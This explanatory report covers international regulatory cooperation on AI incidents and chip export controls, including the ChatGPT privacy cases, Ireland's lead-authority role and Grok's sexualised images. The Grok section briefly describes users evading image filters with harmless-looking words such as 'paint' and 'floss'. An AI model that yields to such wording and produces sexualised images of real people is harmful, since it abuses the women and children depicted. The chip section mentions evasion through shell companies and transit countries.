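# Cross-border regulatory cooperation on AI incidents and chip export controls

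## How regulators act outside their own borders

In cross-border regulatory cooperation, authorities in one country help those in another get evidence, documents or enforcement that they cannot get themselves. Banking supervisors and competition authorities have done this for decades. Privacy and AI authorities began cooperating later, as companies started to offer the same chatbots and image generators in many countries. Customs and police now need such cooperation to trace AI chips, whose export the United States has restricted since October 2022.

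Suppose a chatbot run from California exposes the private conversations of users in Italy. The Italian regulator may well have jurisdiction, because EU data protection law applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. But the server logs, the engineers who can explain them and most of the company's money are in California, and the regulator cannot send inspectors into an office in San Francisco, summon an employee there or take a fine out of a US bank account. In *Report on international data protection enforcement cooperation*, a study for the EU's board of privacy regulators, Kastlová (2025) found that authorities repeatedly named the lack of any means to enforce their decisions against companies abroad as a significant gap.

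Chip cases also require evidence from abroad, but they involve more countries. The Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), described a police inquiry into servers that companies had exported through Singapore to Malaysia. The police suspected that the servers had then gone elsewhere. Declarations made in Singapore could not show whether they had, so the police had to request records from the country the servers came from and the countries they might have reached.

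### Five routes to evidence abroad

| Route | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | A formal request between governments in a criminal case | The receiving country's central authority, and a court where force is necessary | Statements, searches, seized records |
| Memorandum of understanding | A non-binding text that two agencies sign in advance | Each agency, case by case | Contacts, shared analysis, joint investigations, but no new powers |
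| Sharing law | A written request with a promise of confidentiality | The agency that holds the files | Confidential files, sometimes fresh evidence |
| Company waiver | The company's written consent | The company | Permission for regulators to exchange what they already hold |
| Voluntary disclosure | A letter with questions, or nothing at all | The company | Whatever the company chooses to send |

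Mutual legal assistance begins when a prosecutor or police force needs help from abroad. The country's central authority, often its justice ministry, sends the request to its counterpart, which checks it against the treaty and its own law. The Singapore government's model form for search-and-seizure requests, for example, has spaces for how confidential the request must stay, how the evidence should be set out, and a deadline with a reason for it, such as a trial date. It ends with an undertaking of reciprocity. *The Practitioner's Guide for Asset Recovery* lists the steps Singapore takes when it receives a request, including consulting the agencies concerned and the requesting state, notifying the Minister for Law and applying to the courts.

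US law generally forbids online providers to give the contents of messages directly to foreign police, so all foreign requests for such evidence pass through the Justice Department's Criminal Division. This route can work well. The department's *Performance Budget FY 2027 Congressional Submission* describes dozens of French requests, covering more than 175 electronic accounts, in the hunt for Mohamed Amra, a drug trafficker whose associates had killed two French officials while freeing him. French and Romanian police later arrested Amra and ten accomplices.

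This route is also slow. In the same submission, the department wrote that the office handling these requests "cannot keep up with the ever-growing demand" and that foreign partners risk longer waits. Departments seeking funding tend to make such claims, but nothing suggests that demand is falling. A more basic limit is that the route exists for criminal cases, so a privacy regulator seeking an administrative fine usually cannot use it.

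Regulators with civil powers therefore rely more on memoranda of understanding. A memorandum names contact points and sets terms for how each side handles the other's material, but either side can still refuse any request. In 2024 and 2025, the British and Canadian privacy authorities used one, with separate terms of reference, to investigate a data breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe. Kastlová recounts that they gathered evidence together, issued a preliminary report and wrote jointly to the trustees when the company went into bankruptcy. The non-binding memorandum was probably enough because both authorities already had their own powers over the company.

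Memoranda also depend on relations between governments. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Chinese consumer protection officials proposed an agreement on voluntary investigative cooperation to US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff in 2024, but nothing followed.

Two regulators may each hold a company's confidential documents but be forbidden to compare them until the company signs a waiver. The company can lift this restriction because it exists for the company's own benefit. Companies readily sign such waivers in merger reviews, where they want a quick decision, but a company under investigation for an AI incident has much less to gain from signing one.

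Voluntary disclosure takes two forms. In the first, a regulator asks a foreign company for information, and a company with customers in the regulator's country has some reason to reply. The company still chooses what to send, and the regulator has little way of knowing what is missing. Singapore's police sought information about the US server supplier Supermicro in this way, and the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs reported "limited cooperation" from the company. In the second, a company reports its own violation. BIS, the US agency that runs export controls, treats a prompt report as a reason to reduce the penalty, so companies sometimes bring evidence that no official knew to ask for.

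### The SAFE WEB Act

The FTC, which polices consumer fraud, privacy promises and data security in the United States, is the home regulator for a large share of the world's technology companies. Until 2006 it could not share confidential files from consumer cases with foreign agencies. In an earlier statement to Congress, the FTC gave the example of a Canadian telemarketer that agencies in both countries were investigating but could not share information about. Congress changed this with the US SAFE WEB Act (*Undertaking Spam, Spyware, and Fraud with Enforcers Beyond Borders Act of 2006*).

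The Act gives the FTC two powers to help foreign agencies. One is to share material already in its files, including documents it obtained by compulsion. The foreign agency must first certify in writing that it will keep the material confidential and use it only for law enforcement, and must name its legal basis for keeping it confidential. A memorandum of understanding can provide this certification for all later cases, which is one practical reason to sign one.

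The FTC can also open an investigation on a foreign agency's behalf, using all its normal powers, and can ask a US court to appoint its lawyers to gather evidence for foreign proceedings. Here the conditions are stricter. The foreign agency must state in writing that it is investigating possible violations of laws against fraudulent or deceptive commercial practices, or against practices "substantially similar" to those the FTC's own laws prohibit. The FTC must then weigh all relevant factors, and the Act names three of them:

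- whether the foreign agency has agreed to help the FTC in return, or will do so;
- whether helping would prejudice the public interest of the United States;
- whether the conduct injures, or is likely to injure, a significant number of people.

Neither power covers competition cases or requests from countries that the State Department has listed as repeated supporters of terrorism. The FTC also may not use the investigative power against banks or telephone carriers.

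By October 2023 the FTC had answered 175 requests for files from 43 agencies in 20 countries, and had issued more than 140 compulsory demands for information for foreign agencies in 67 investigations (FTC, 2023). The file requests averaged about ten a year, and 23 of the 43 agencies are Canadian or British. Most of the FTC's examples involve consumer fraud such as fake shops, sweepstakes and telemarketing, but two come close to the cases an AI regulator would bring. After hackers exposed the data of 36 million users of the dating site Ashley Madison in 2015, the FTC shared information with the Canadian and Australian privacy authorities, and all three reached settlements with the company. The FTC also shared information with the British privacy regulator about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users.

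Besides providing for cooperation, the Act confirms that the FTC can act against conduct inside the United States that harms people elsewhere, and can seek compensation for foreign victims. The FTC could therefore help an Italian user harmed by such conduct, if it chose to take the case.

These powers expire on 30 September 2027. The FTC (2026) has again asked Congress to make the Act permanent and warned that a lapse would significantly curtail its work with foreign partners.

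### Reciprocity, dual unlawfulness and confidentiality

Reciprocity means that an authority helps only those who can help it in return. Under US law it is one factor for the FTC to weigh, while the Swiss privacy authority cannot cooperate formally unless the other side guarantees it. In mutual legal assistance, a treaty usually establishes reciprocity. According to *Mutual Legal Assistance*, by the Singapore Attorney-General's Chambers, countries without a treaty may still receive help if they undertake to return it. The condition keeps the burden from falling on one side, but it is awkward when nearly all the companies are in one country, because a small regulator may need American evidence every year and never hold anything that an American agency wants.

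Dual unlawfulness, called dual criminality in criminal cases, is the condition that the conduct would also break the law of the country asked for help. The Singapore Ministry of Law (2014) gave the usual justification, that a state should not use its powers to promote aims at odds with its own standards of acceptable behaviour. Singapore's law at that time required it to reject every request that failed the test. Under a version of the rule, Canada's privacy authority can share information only about conduct substantially similar to a breach of Canadian law.

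Under the softer test in the SAFE WEB Act, the foreign law must prohibit the same kind of practice as US law, but the particular conduct need not violate US law. How much this helps with AI depends on the complaint. A complaint that a chatbot company left users' data unsecured is similar to cases the FTC already handles, since it has brought more than 90 data security actions of its own. A complaint under a law with no American counterpart is less likely to meet the test, and the American government may object to the law itself. In August 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to large technology companies criticising the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms, and the UK's Online Safety Act. He argued that such laws push companies towards censorship and weaker security for Americans. An agency whose chairman holds that view could easily conclude that helping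 to enforce those laws would prejudice the US public interest.

Confidentiality protects trade secrets, personal data and ongoing investigations, but the term has no common definition. Kastlová found that some authorities treat virtually everything they receive as confidential, even where their law does not require it. The Korean authority reported that it may not share any material from its investigations with third parties. EU privacy regulators often cite their duty of professional secrecy. Kastlová argues that they misread this duty, because the EU regulation that imposes it also requires them to cooperate with foreign authorities, and the duty cannot have been meant to cancel that requirement. The argument is reasonable, but officials risk a lawsuit if they share too much and, at worst, a complaint from abroad if they share too little.

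Agencies that receive files from abroad must also keep them confidential. A foreign agency will hesitate to send files to a U.S. regulator if a journalist can get them through a freedom of information request, so Congress exempted foreign material from disclosure when the sender asks for confidential treatment.

Legal obstacles are not the only barrier to cooperation. Most of the privacy authorities in Kastlová's survey could in theory investigate on a foreign counterpart's behalf, but none had done so outside the European system. The FTC was among those surveyed, so its 140-odd demands were presumably made for police, consumer and telecommunications agencies.

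### Why US law follows a chip

US export controls attach to goods, so they apply to American-made items anywhere in the world. They also apply to many foreign-made items that contain enough controlled American parts, or that a factory produced with American technology, software or equipment. That last test matters most for AI chips, because companies such as Nvidia design them in the United States and have most of them manufactured in Taiwan. A resale from a Malaysian company to a Chinese one may therefore need US government permission even if no American takes part. If the controls ended at the first border, a forbidden buyer could get the goods through an intermediary in a permitted country.

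BIS grants permission by issuing a licence. The seller's application names the goods, the buyer, the final user and the intended use. BIS consults other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy, and then approves the application, refuses it or attaches conditions such as a ban on resale. The rules on which chips and destinations need a licence have changed repeatedly, most recently in November 2026.

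In a post-shipment verification, US officials visit the declared site to look for the goods. They have no power to force entry abroad, so a visit depends on the consent of the company and the host government. The June 2025 inspection of the Singapore company Megaspeed was voluntary in this sense. If a visit is refused, BIS can make it harder for the company to buy US goods in future. A successful visit shows only where the servers were on that day, and they could be moved afterwards.

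The Entity List is the heavier sanction. Once BIS lists a company, anyone in any country needs a licence to send it controlled US goods, and BIS usually refuses. This works without a foreign court because suppliers want to keep buying American products themselves. However, a buyer can evade the listing by setting up a new company under a new name faster than officials can find it.

A transit country is bound by treaties it has joined and by UN Security Council sanctions, but not by another country's domestic statutes. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs has written that Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", though it expects companies to take such controls into account and does not condone the use of fraud to get around them. A prosecutor in a transit country therefore needs a local offence. Diversion itself may be legal there, but lying to a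 supplier or to customs about where the servers will end up is not. This need for dual unlawfulness explains why chip cases outside the United States tend to centre on false statements.

### Few companies, with a great deal of money

A small number of firms build the leading AI models, and even fewer design the chips. Regulators therefore have few companies to watch, and the important records are kept in a few places. One correction by a developer can protect users everywhere. Chip controls also depend on this concentration, because a government can hope to trace the products of two or three designers but not those of a thousand.

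Technology companies are hard to regulate partly because they hold nearly all the evidence about their own systems, so an outside authority often cannot frame a good question without their help. They also have some choice over who regulates them. Under EU data protection law, the lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main European establishment, and many American firms have put theirs in Ireland.

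Wealthy companies can contest a regulator's decision for years. The European Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, and Intel fought the fine in court until it won in 2024. By contrast, one privacy authority in Kastlová's survey has a single inspector and no international department.

Companies can also withhold products from a market. In January 2021 Google threatened to pull its search engine out of Australia over a law that would make it pay news publishers. Parliament passed an amended law the following month, and Google stayed. In 2024 Meta said it would keep its next multimodal AI models out of the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether such a statement is a bargaining move or a response to real legal risk. These threats are less effective in large markets than in small ones, which gives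 smaller countries a reason to act together.

How these considerations balance seems to depend mainly on whether the home regulator is willing to use its powers for other countries. With so few companies, its help is very valuable because one demand for documents can serve a dozen countries, but a refusal affects every other authority. Ferguson's letters suggest that a single agency's willingness can differ from one foreign law to the next.

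## The ChatGPT privacy investigations in Europe and Canada

The FTC is OpenAI's home regulator, but the foreign privacy authorities that investigated ChatGPT from 2023 got most of their evidence from OpenAI. Italy's regulator acted quickly and alone, and a court later annulled its fine because responsibility for the company had passed to Ireland. A joint investigation by four Canadian regulators took three years and resulted in a list of changes but no fine.

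### Italy's ban and the European task force

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of it from the press and opened a case on its own initiative, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it issued an emergency order that temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there.

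The ban gave the Garante leverage that a letter with questions would not have. OpenAI offered to cooperate, and on 11 April the Garante suspended the ban while ordering several measures, including an information campaign in the main Italian media. OpenAI also promised a more visible privacy policy and a form for people in the EU to opt out of having their data used for training, according to the IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April. The Garante sent two rounds of questions that year, and OpenAI answered both.

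Other regulators also opened cases. Poland's began in September 2023 after a complaint from a privacy researcher, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, had set up a ChatGPT task force in April 2023. Its members exchanged information, drew up a common questionnaire for OpenAI and published preliminary views in May 2024. They wrote, for example, that warning users about wrong answers did not meet the legal duty to keep personal data accurate. The task force had no powers, so only a national authority could impose a ban or fine.

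### How the lead-authority system works

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, normally gives a cross-border case to one lead authority, so that a dozen European regulators do not investigate the same company in parallel. The lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. The case then goes through five steps.

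1. Someone complains to the regulator in their own country, or a regulator notices a problem itself. If the processing substantially affects people in several countries, the case goes to the lead authority.
2. The lead authority investigates. Regulators can ask one another for help along the way, and Ireland's received 1,015 such requests in 2025, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).
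3. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, who have four weeks to object. An objection must be "relevant and reasoned", so a regulator has to show what is wrong with the draft and why it matters for people's rights.
4. The lead authority amends the draft or refers the dispute to the EDPB, which settles it with a binding vote.
5. The lead authority issues the final decision, which the company can challenge in that country's courts.

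Objections can greatly change the outcome. In a case about Facebook users' data, the Irish regulator proposed ordering Meta to stop sending the data to the United States but not fining it. Other regulators objected, the EDPB insisted on a fine, and in May 2023 Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion.

Other regulators can still handle purely local cases, take urgent provisional measures, or take over a case that the lead authority declines. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so any national regulator can act against it on its own territory. OpenAI had no EU establishment when Italy banned ChatGPT.

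### The move to Ireland and the annulled fine

OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug and six days before Italy's ban. On 15 February 2024 the subsidiary took over the service for European users, and the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) formally recognised it as OpenAI's European establishment. ITPro read the move as an effort to reduce regulatory friction. That may be right, but OpenAI had founded the subsidiary before Italy acted.

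By then the Garante was already well into its case. It had notified OpenAI of the alleged violations on 26 January 2024, three weeks before Ireland took over as lead authority. The Garante split the file. It sent Ireland the material on violations it thought were still going on and kept those it considered finished. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. According to the Garante, OpenAI had:

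- failed to report the March 2023 breach to it;
- started training its models without identifying a legal basis for using personal data;
- explained its use of data poorly;
- put no age checks in place;
- never run the campaign the Garante had ordered in 2023.

OpenAI challenged the decision, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the decision entirely. The judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority, and did not examine the others, so no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

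The GDPR has no rule for a company that acquires an establishment during a case. The judge therefore relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which any pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a regulator has already taken a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion described its subject as "mainly" continuing violations, and argued that finished ones stayed with the regulator that was competent when they happened. The judge thought "mainly" showed only where the problem comes up most often. Under the Garante's approach, a court would also have to classify the violation before it knew whether the regulator could rule on it. In the judge's view, several regulators could then end up handling parts of the same case. Other European regulators had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

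Christakis and Monga (2026) dispute the Rome court's reasoning in *Establish, Then Escape?*. They argue that a lead authority gets its powers from a company's establishment in its country, so it is doubtful that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had one there, and if Ireland cannot, no regulator can. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that about a dozen European regulators are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. Under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could open an EU office a month before the first fine, and those regulators would have to give up all their pending cases.

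The judge's reading of the wording seems stronger, since the opinion speaks of any pending procedure. But the gap that Christakis and Monga describe is real unless Ireland decides that its powers apply retroactively, and there is little sign yet that this will be tested. None of the ten final decisions that the DPC issued in 2025, or of the three inquiries it announced that year, concerned OpenAI. The two scholars suggest that the question may be one for the EU's Court of Justice. In Italy, the only further appeal is to the Court of Cassation, on points of law.

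The annulled decision was also the only GDPR fine for the launch of a generative AI product. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) called the Garante's findings difficult to contest on the merits but questioned the size of the fine. The law firm Advant Nctm considered the ruling a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. Italy's three years of work produced mostly the concessions OpenAI made in the first month, while the ban was in force.

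### Four Canadian regulators, one investigation

The Canadian case began in April 2023 with a complaint that OpenAI had collected and used a person's information without consent. A month later the federal privacy commissioner closed the complaint and opened a broader investigation with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. Each regulator acted under its own privacy law, which allowed it to start a case without a complaint. They worked together to pool their expertise and to spare themselves and OpenAI four parallel inquiries, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

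The regulators shared the evidence but applied their laws separately. Between November 2023 and May 2024, investigators in the federal office's laboratory tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ChatGPT then used, as ordinary users. They also interviewed OpenAI employees in San Francisco, in Canada and online. OpenAI's lawyers supplied long written accounts of how it trained its models, along with the results of its internal evaluations. Canadian officials could not have forced an employee in San Francisco to talk, so the investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

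OpenAI took part in the Canadian investigation but disputed the regulators' right to conduct it. It argued that Canadian law could not cover anything it did before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, because it had no office or staff in the country. The regulators applied the Canadian test of a "real and substantial connection". They reasoned that OpenAI had trained its models partly on Canadians' information, and that this training was inseparable from the service it later sold to Canadians. The Canadian regulators therefore claimed authority over OpenAI's conduct before the release, whereas in Rome the company's move into Ireland removed the Italian regulator's power over earlier conduct.

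OpenAI also argued that the federal and British Columbian regulators could not both have jurisdiction. The regulators replied that a federal order leaves activity within the province to provincial law, and that Canadian courts accept overlapping privacy regulation. In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings on OpenAI*, Scassa (2026) noted that Facebook and the facial recognition company Clearview AI had raised similar objections. She found it disappointing that large American companies so regularly question whether Canadian privacy law applies to them.

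In their report of 6 May 2026, the four regulators accepted that building ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose but found that OpenAI had collected far too much personal information for it. More than 99 percent of the data for the first stage of training came from publicly accessible websites, including social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health and politics and where children post. The regulators also found that OpenAI had no valid consent and had launched ChatGPT without a finished policy on how long to keep personal data. It had never measured how accurate the models' statements about people were.

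OpenAI disagreed with most of this but had changed a good deal during the investigation. It retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025. For later models it built a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other identifying details in training data, and it adopted rules on how long to keep data. After further talks it promised more, with the last deadlines falling six months after the report:

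- a notice, before a signed-out user's first message, that people may review chats and OpenAI may train on them;
- clearer files for users who ask for their own data;
- controls to keep retired datasets out of active model development;
- a test of a safeguard that stops ChatGPT from revealing the names and birth dates of public figures' minor relatives;
- quarterly reports to the regulators, with evidence, until it has met every commitment.

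These promises fall short of what the regulators first requested. The regulators had recommended that OpenAI stop collecting training data from sources full of personal information, such as social media, but OpenAI offered to filter the data instead. They had also wanted a permanent, conspicuous warning in ChatGPT about sharing sensitive information, but OpenAI promised a notice that appears once to people who have not signed in. The filter is probably the largest gain because it affects every later model, and therefore people outside Canada too. The regulators have OpenAI's description of how the filter works but did not test the newer models themselves.

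The four regulators disagreed about whether this was enough. The federal commissioner declared the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved". British Columbia and Alberta called it unresolved because their laws are more specific about consent and because, in their view, OpenAI cannot obtain consent for data it scraped from the web. Quebec's regulator considered the complaint conditionally resolved on purposes, individual rights and accountability, but unresolved on consent and on how long OpenAI keeps data. It also found that ChatGPT's default setting should have kept users' chats out of training. All four regulators nevertheless agreed to monitor OpenAI's commitments together, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

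Scassa wrote that the joint investigation model began to falter in this case. Earlier joint investigations had helped to produce a common reading of the four laws, but this one left companies facing different answers in different provinces. She also doubted the federal commissioner's reasoning that, with the new safeguards, OpenAI could rely on implied consent. She called such consent close to fantasy for people whose posts a company has scraped. She blamed the law more than the commissioner, because Canada has no equivalent of "legitimate interests", the ground on which EU law lets companies use some data without consent. She still saw value in a negotiated result that probably avoids litigation.

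The negotiated outcome also reflects the regulators' powers. The federal commissioner can only make recommendations, while the three provincial regulators can issue orders. Quebec's regulator said it would consider how OpenAI carries out the recommendations before deciding whether to issue one. A company that has already promised changes has less reason to spend years in court, as OpenAI did over the Italian fine.

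### How often regulators cooperate

Regulators cooperate much less often when they share neither a country, as the Canadian regulators do, nor a law, as EU regulators do. The EDPB published Kastlová's report on such cooperation in February 2026. It draws on desk research and an April 2025 questionnaire sent to regulators in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and in countries whose privacy protection the EU has recognised as adequate. Eighteen answered, and some of the answers came from a parallel questionnaire among the G7 countries.

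Half of the regulators reported at most one formal enforcement case with a regulator outside the EU system in the past five years. Most of the cooperation they described was less formal, such as exchanges of good practice or joint letters through the Global Privacy Assembly, the regulators' worldwide forum. The sample was small, at 18 regulators. Those interested in cooperation may have been more likely to reply, so formal cases could be even rarer than the survey suggests.

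Kastlová ranked the obstacles by how often regulators mentioned them. Legal barriers came first, above all limits on sharing confidential information, using investigative powers for a foreign regulator and enforcing decisions abroad. A lack of staff and money came second, and reciprocity and dual unlawfulness came third. The fourth was the lack of any unit or procedure for international work, especially in small countries.

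Britain and Canada were the exceptions, and their joint investigation of 23andMe shows how cooperation can work. In 2023 hackers spent months logging in to customers' accounts with passwords stolen from other websites, and reached the data of almost seven million people. The regulators announced the investigation in June 2024 and reported a year later that 23andMe had lacked basic protections, such as a compulsory second login step. The company is American and held the evidence, but it had customers in both countries, so each regulator had its own powers over it. Both regulators praised the resources and expertise they gained by working together.

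The 23andMe case was easier than the ChatGPT one because it concerned a single breach, British and Canadian law have similar security requirements, and nobody had to decide whether a new technology was lawful. The results still differed, since Britain fined the company £2.31 million and the Canadian commissioner has no power to fine. By the time the regulators reported, 23andMe was in bankruptcy proceedings in the United States, where a British fine is another claim on its remaining assets.

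### Fines against companies with no local office

About a third of the regulators in the survey, almost all of them European, said they would benefit from help enforcing decisions against companies outside their territory. Clearview AI, which built its facial recognition database from photographs scraped off the web, is the best-known example. Italy, France and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no EU office, maintains that EU law does not apply to it and has not paid.

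European regulators have few ways around this. Even sending official documents abroad can be difficult, because only ten countries have ratified the 1977 European convention that covers it. Under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which covers transfers of personal data, the FTC has promised to prioritise cases that European regulators refer. This promise applies only to American companies that have joined the framework, and it would lead to an American order that could not be used to collect the European fine. Kastlová recommends treaties under which countries enforce one another's decisions, but only governments can negotiate these. She also suggests adapting the confidentiality waivers common in merger cases, which would help with evidence but not with payment.

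OpenAI's behaviour in Italy suggests that a company's plans matter as much as its location. The fine was against the American company, which had no Italian office, but OpenAI still provided a €15 million guarantee to get an Italian court to suspend the decision, presumably because it expected to keep doing business in Europe. A company that had given up on the European market would have no reason to appear in court.

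Regulators can, in principle, collect fines more easily from a company with an EU establishment, which is one advantage of the lead-authority system. Collection is still slow. The DPC has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, but in 2025 it collected €125,000, from a single fine on a public education body in Dublin. An Irish court must confirm each fine before the DPC can collect it, and large companies usually appeal first.

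### Is Ireland a bottleneck?

Critics of the system argue that when most large technology companies choose the same country, one regulator's capacity limits enforcement for the whole EU. At the end of 2025, the DPC had 53 open cross-border inquiries and had issued seven final decisions under the joint procedure that year. At that rate, the open inquiries would take more than seven years to finish. The rate may be rising, since the DPC also issued 88 provisional decisions under the same procedure.

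The length of individual cases gives a more mixed picture.

| Case | Who investigated | Opened | Decided | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23andMe data breach | Britain and Canada | June 2024 | June 2025 | 12 |
| ChatGPT | Italy | March 2023 | November 2024 (annulled 2026) | 20 |
| Meta, data sent to the United States | Ireland as lead authority | August 2020 | May 2023 | 33 |
| ChatGPT | Four Canadian regulators | May 2023 | May 2026 | 36 |
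| TikTok, data sent to China | Ireland as lead authority | September 2021 | April 2025 | 43 |

The Irish cases are long, but the Canadian one took about as long without a lead authority, and a court had stopped the Meta inquiry for some nine months. Hard cases against rich companies seem to take around three years anywhere. But some purely Irish cases, in which no foreign regulator has a say, are even slower. In October 2019 the DPC opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory. It completed its reports in March 2021 but issued a draft decision only in December 2025. That points to delays inside the DPC itself, as critics allege.

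The Data Protection Commission (DPC) stresses the growth in its workload. New cases rose by 45 percent in 2025, and many complainants used AI, which made the documents longer and more complex. Companies also took it to court more often over cross-border inquiries. By the end of the year it had 295 staff, a budget of €29 million and, since October, a third commissioner. It settles many complaints without a formal decision, and in 2025 it notified other European regulators of 163 such settlements, 41 percent more than the year before. This is a fair defence of its work on individual complaints but a weaker one of its work on large inquiries, because a settlement over one person's data does not change how a company trains its models. In April 2025 the DPC opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' posts to train its Grok models, and it was still gathering information at the end of the year.

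The TikTok case shows that investigations can also be delayed because regulators depend on what companies choose to tell them. TikTok had told the DPC throughout that staff in China could view European users' data remotely but that no servers there stored it. In April 2025, after the DPC had sent its draft decision to the other regulators, TikTok admitted that servers in China had stored some of the data. The DPC fined it €530 million over the remote access and opened a second inquiry into the storage.

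The EU has since tried to speed up the process with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which applies from April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to draft a decision, or 12 months in simpler cases, with up to 12 more months in complex ones. It must send the other regulators an early summary of the main issues, so that they can raise disagreements before it writes the draft. The regulation also sets common rules on which complaints regulators must accept and on when companies and complainants may comment. A regulator can close a case early if the company has fixed the problem and the complainant does not object.

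If these limits had applied to the TikTok case, the DPC would have needed a draft by about the end of 2023, more than a year before it circulated one. However, the regulation gives the DPC no extra staff, and its deadlines do not cover the courts, where TikTok is contesting the fine.

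## The Grok image investigations

The sexualised images that Grok produced around the turn of 2026 were public, and authorities in at least eight countries acted within weeks. By contrast, the ChatGPT investigations dealt mainly with training data, and few people could see the harm directly. In February, 61 privacy authorities promised to share information about their approaches, but there is little sign that regulators in different countries exchanged evidence about Grok.

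### How the images spread

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI and the social platform X have had the same owner since March 2025. People can use Grok inside X, through a separate app and website, or by tagging the @Grok account in a public X thread. Everyone in the thread can see the images that the @Grok account posts, but images made in the other ways stay private unless the user shares a link.

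In late December 2025 xAI added a button for editing any image on X, including photographs posted by others. Users soon got around the filters with harmless-looking words such as "paint" or "floss", and @Grok produced sexualised pictures of real women and children. This account comes from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's federal privacy law. The companies told the commissioner they noticed the problem on 28 December. On 8 January xAI stopped @Grok from answering such requests and limited image generation through the account to paying users. It extended the block on sexualised deepfakes to the rest of Grok on 14 January.

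Nobody has a reliable count of the sexualised images Grok made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about 3 million in eleven days, including more than 23,000 of children, while some press reports put the total at 1.8 million. When the Canadian commissioner asked for figures, X said it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, and xAI said it had no reliable way to produce figures for the separate Grok app.

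### Who acted, and under which law

Malaysia and Indonesia went straight to blocking Grok in January, according to *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026). Malaysia restored access the same month, after X had added safeguards. Indonesia required formal registration as a provider in the country and changes to content moderation before it would restore access.

India's technology ministry warned X, and officials said the company could lose its legal protections. X reported that it had blocked more than 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts, but this reportedly did not satisfy the officials. In Brazil, the consumer agency, the data protection authority and federal prosecutors jointly gave xAI 30 days to stop the images. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent X questions but had not opened a formal case by late January.

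Formal proceedings took longer to begin, and most are unfinished.

| Authority | Law | Opened | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Online Safety Act | 12 January 2026 | Open, no provisional findings by mid-October |
| Federal privacy commissioner, Canada | PIPEDA | 15 January 2026 | Violation established in June, complaint unresolved |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 26 January 2026 | Undecided |
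| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), UK | UK data protection law | 3 February 2026 | No decision known |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | GDPR | 16 February 2026 | No decision known |
| Paris prosecutor, France | Criminal law | January 2025, later widened to Grok | With investigating judges since May |
| Attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon | State consumer protection laws | 23 November 2026 | Lawsuits pending |

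Ofcom opened its case 15 days after the companies noticed the problem, and Ireland's regulator opened its case after 50 days. Biometric Update's *French prosecutors open probe into X, xAI over deepfakes* reports that by May, Spain and the Netherlands had also begun inquiries and California's attorney general was looking into Grok.

The choice of law mattered because Grok is available both within X and as a separate app. The Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots, so Ofcom could investigate X but not the creation of images in the Grok app. The ICO, which enforces privacy law, could open cases against both X and xAI. The EU has a similar gap. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) describes the Digital Services Act as giving the Commission strong powers over platforms such as X, but not clearly over AI systems such as Grok.

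Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that the Act still required X to assess Grok's risks because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. If the Commission accepts Vergnolle's argument, the gap will matter less for chatbots built into large platforms, but not for standalone ones.

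### The statement by 61 privacy authorities

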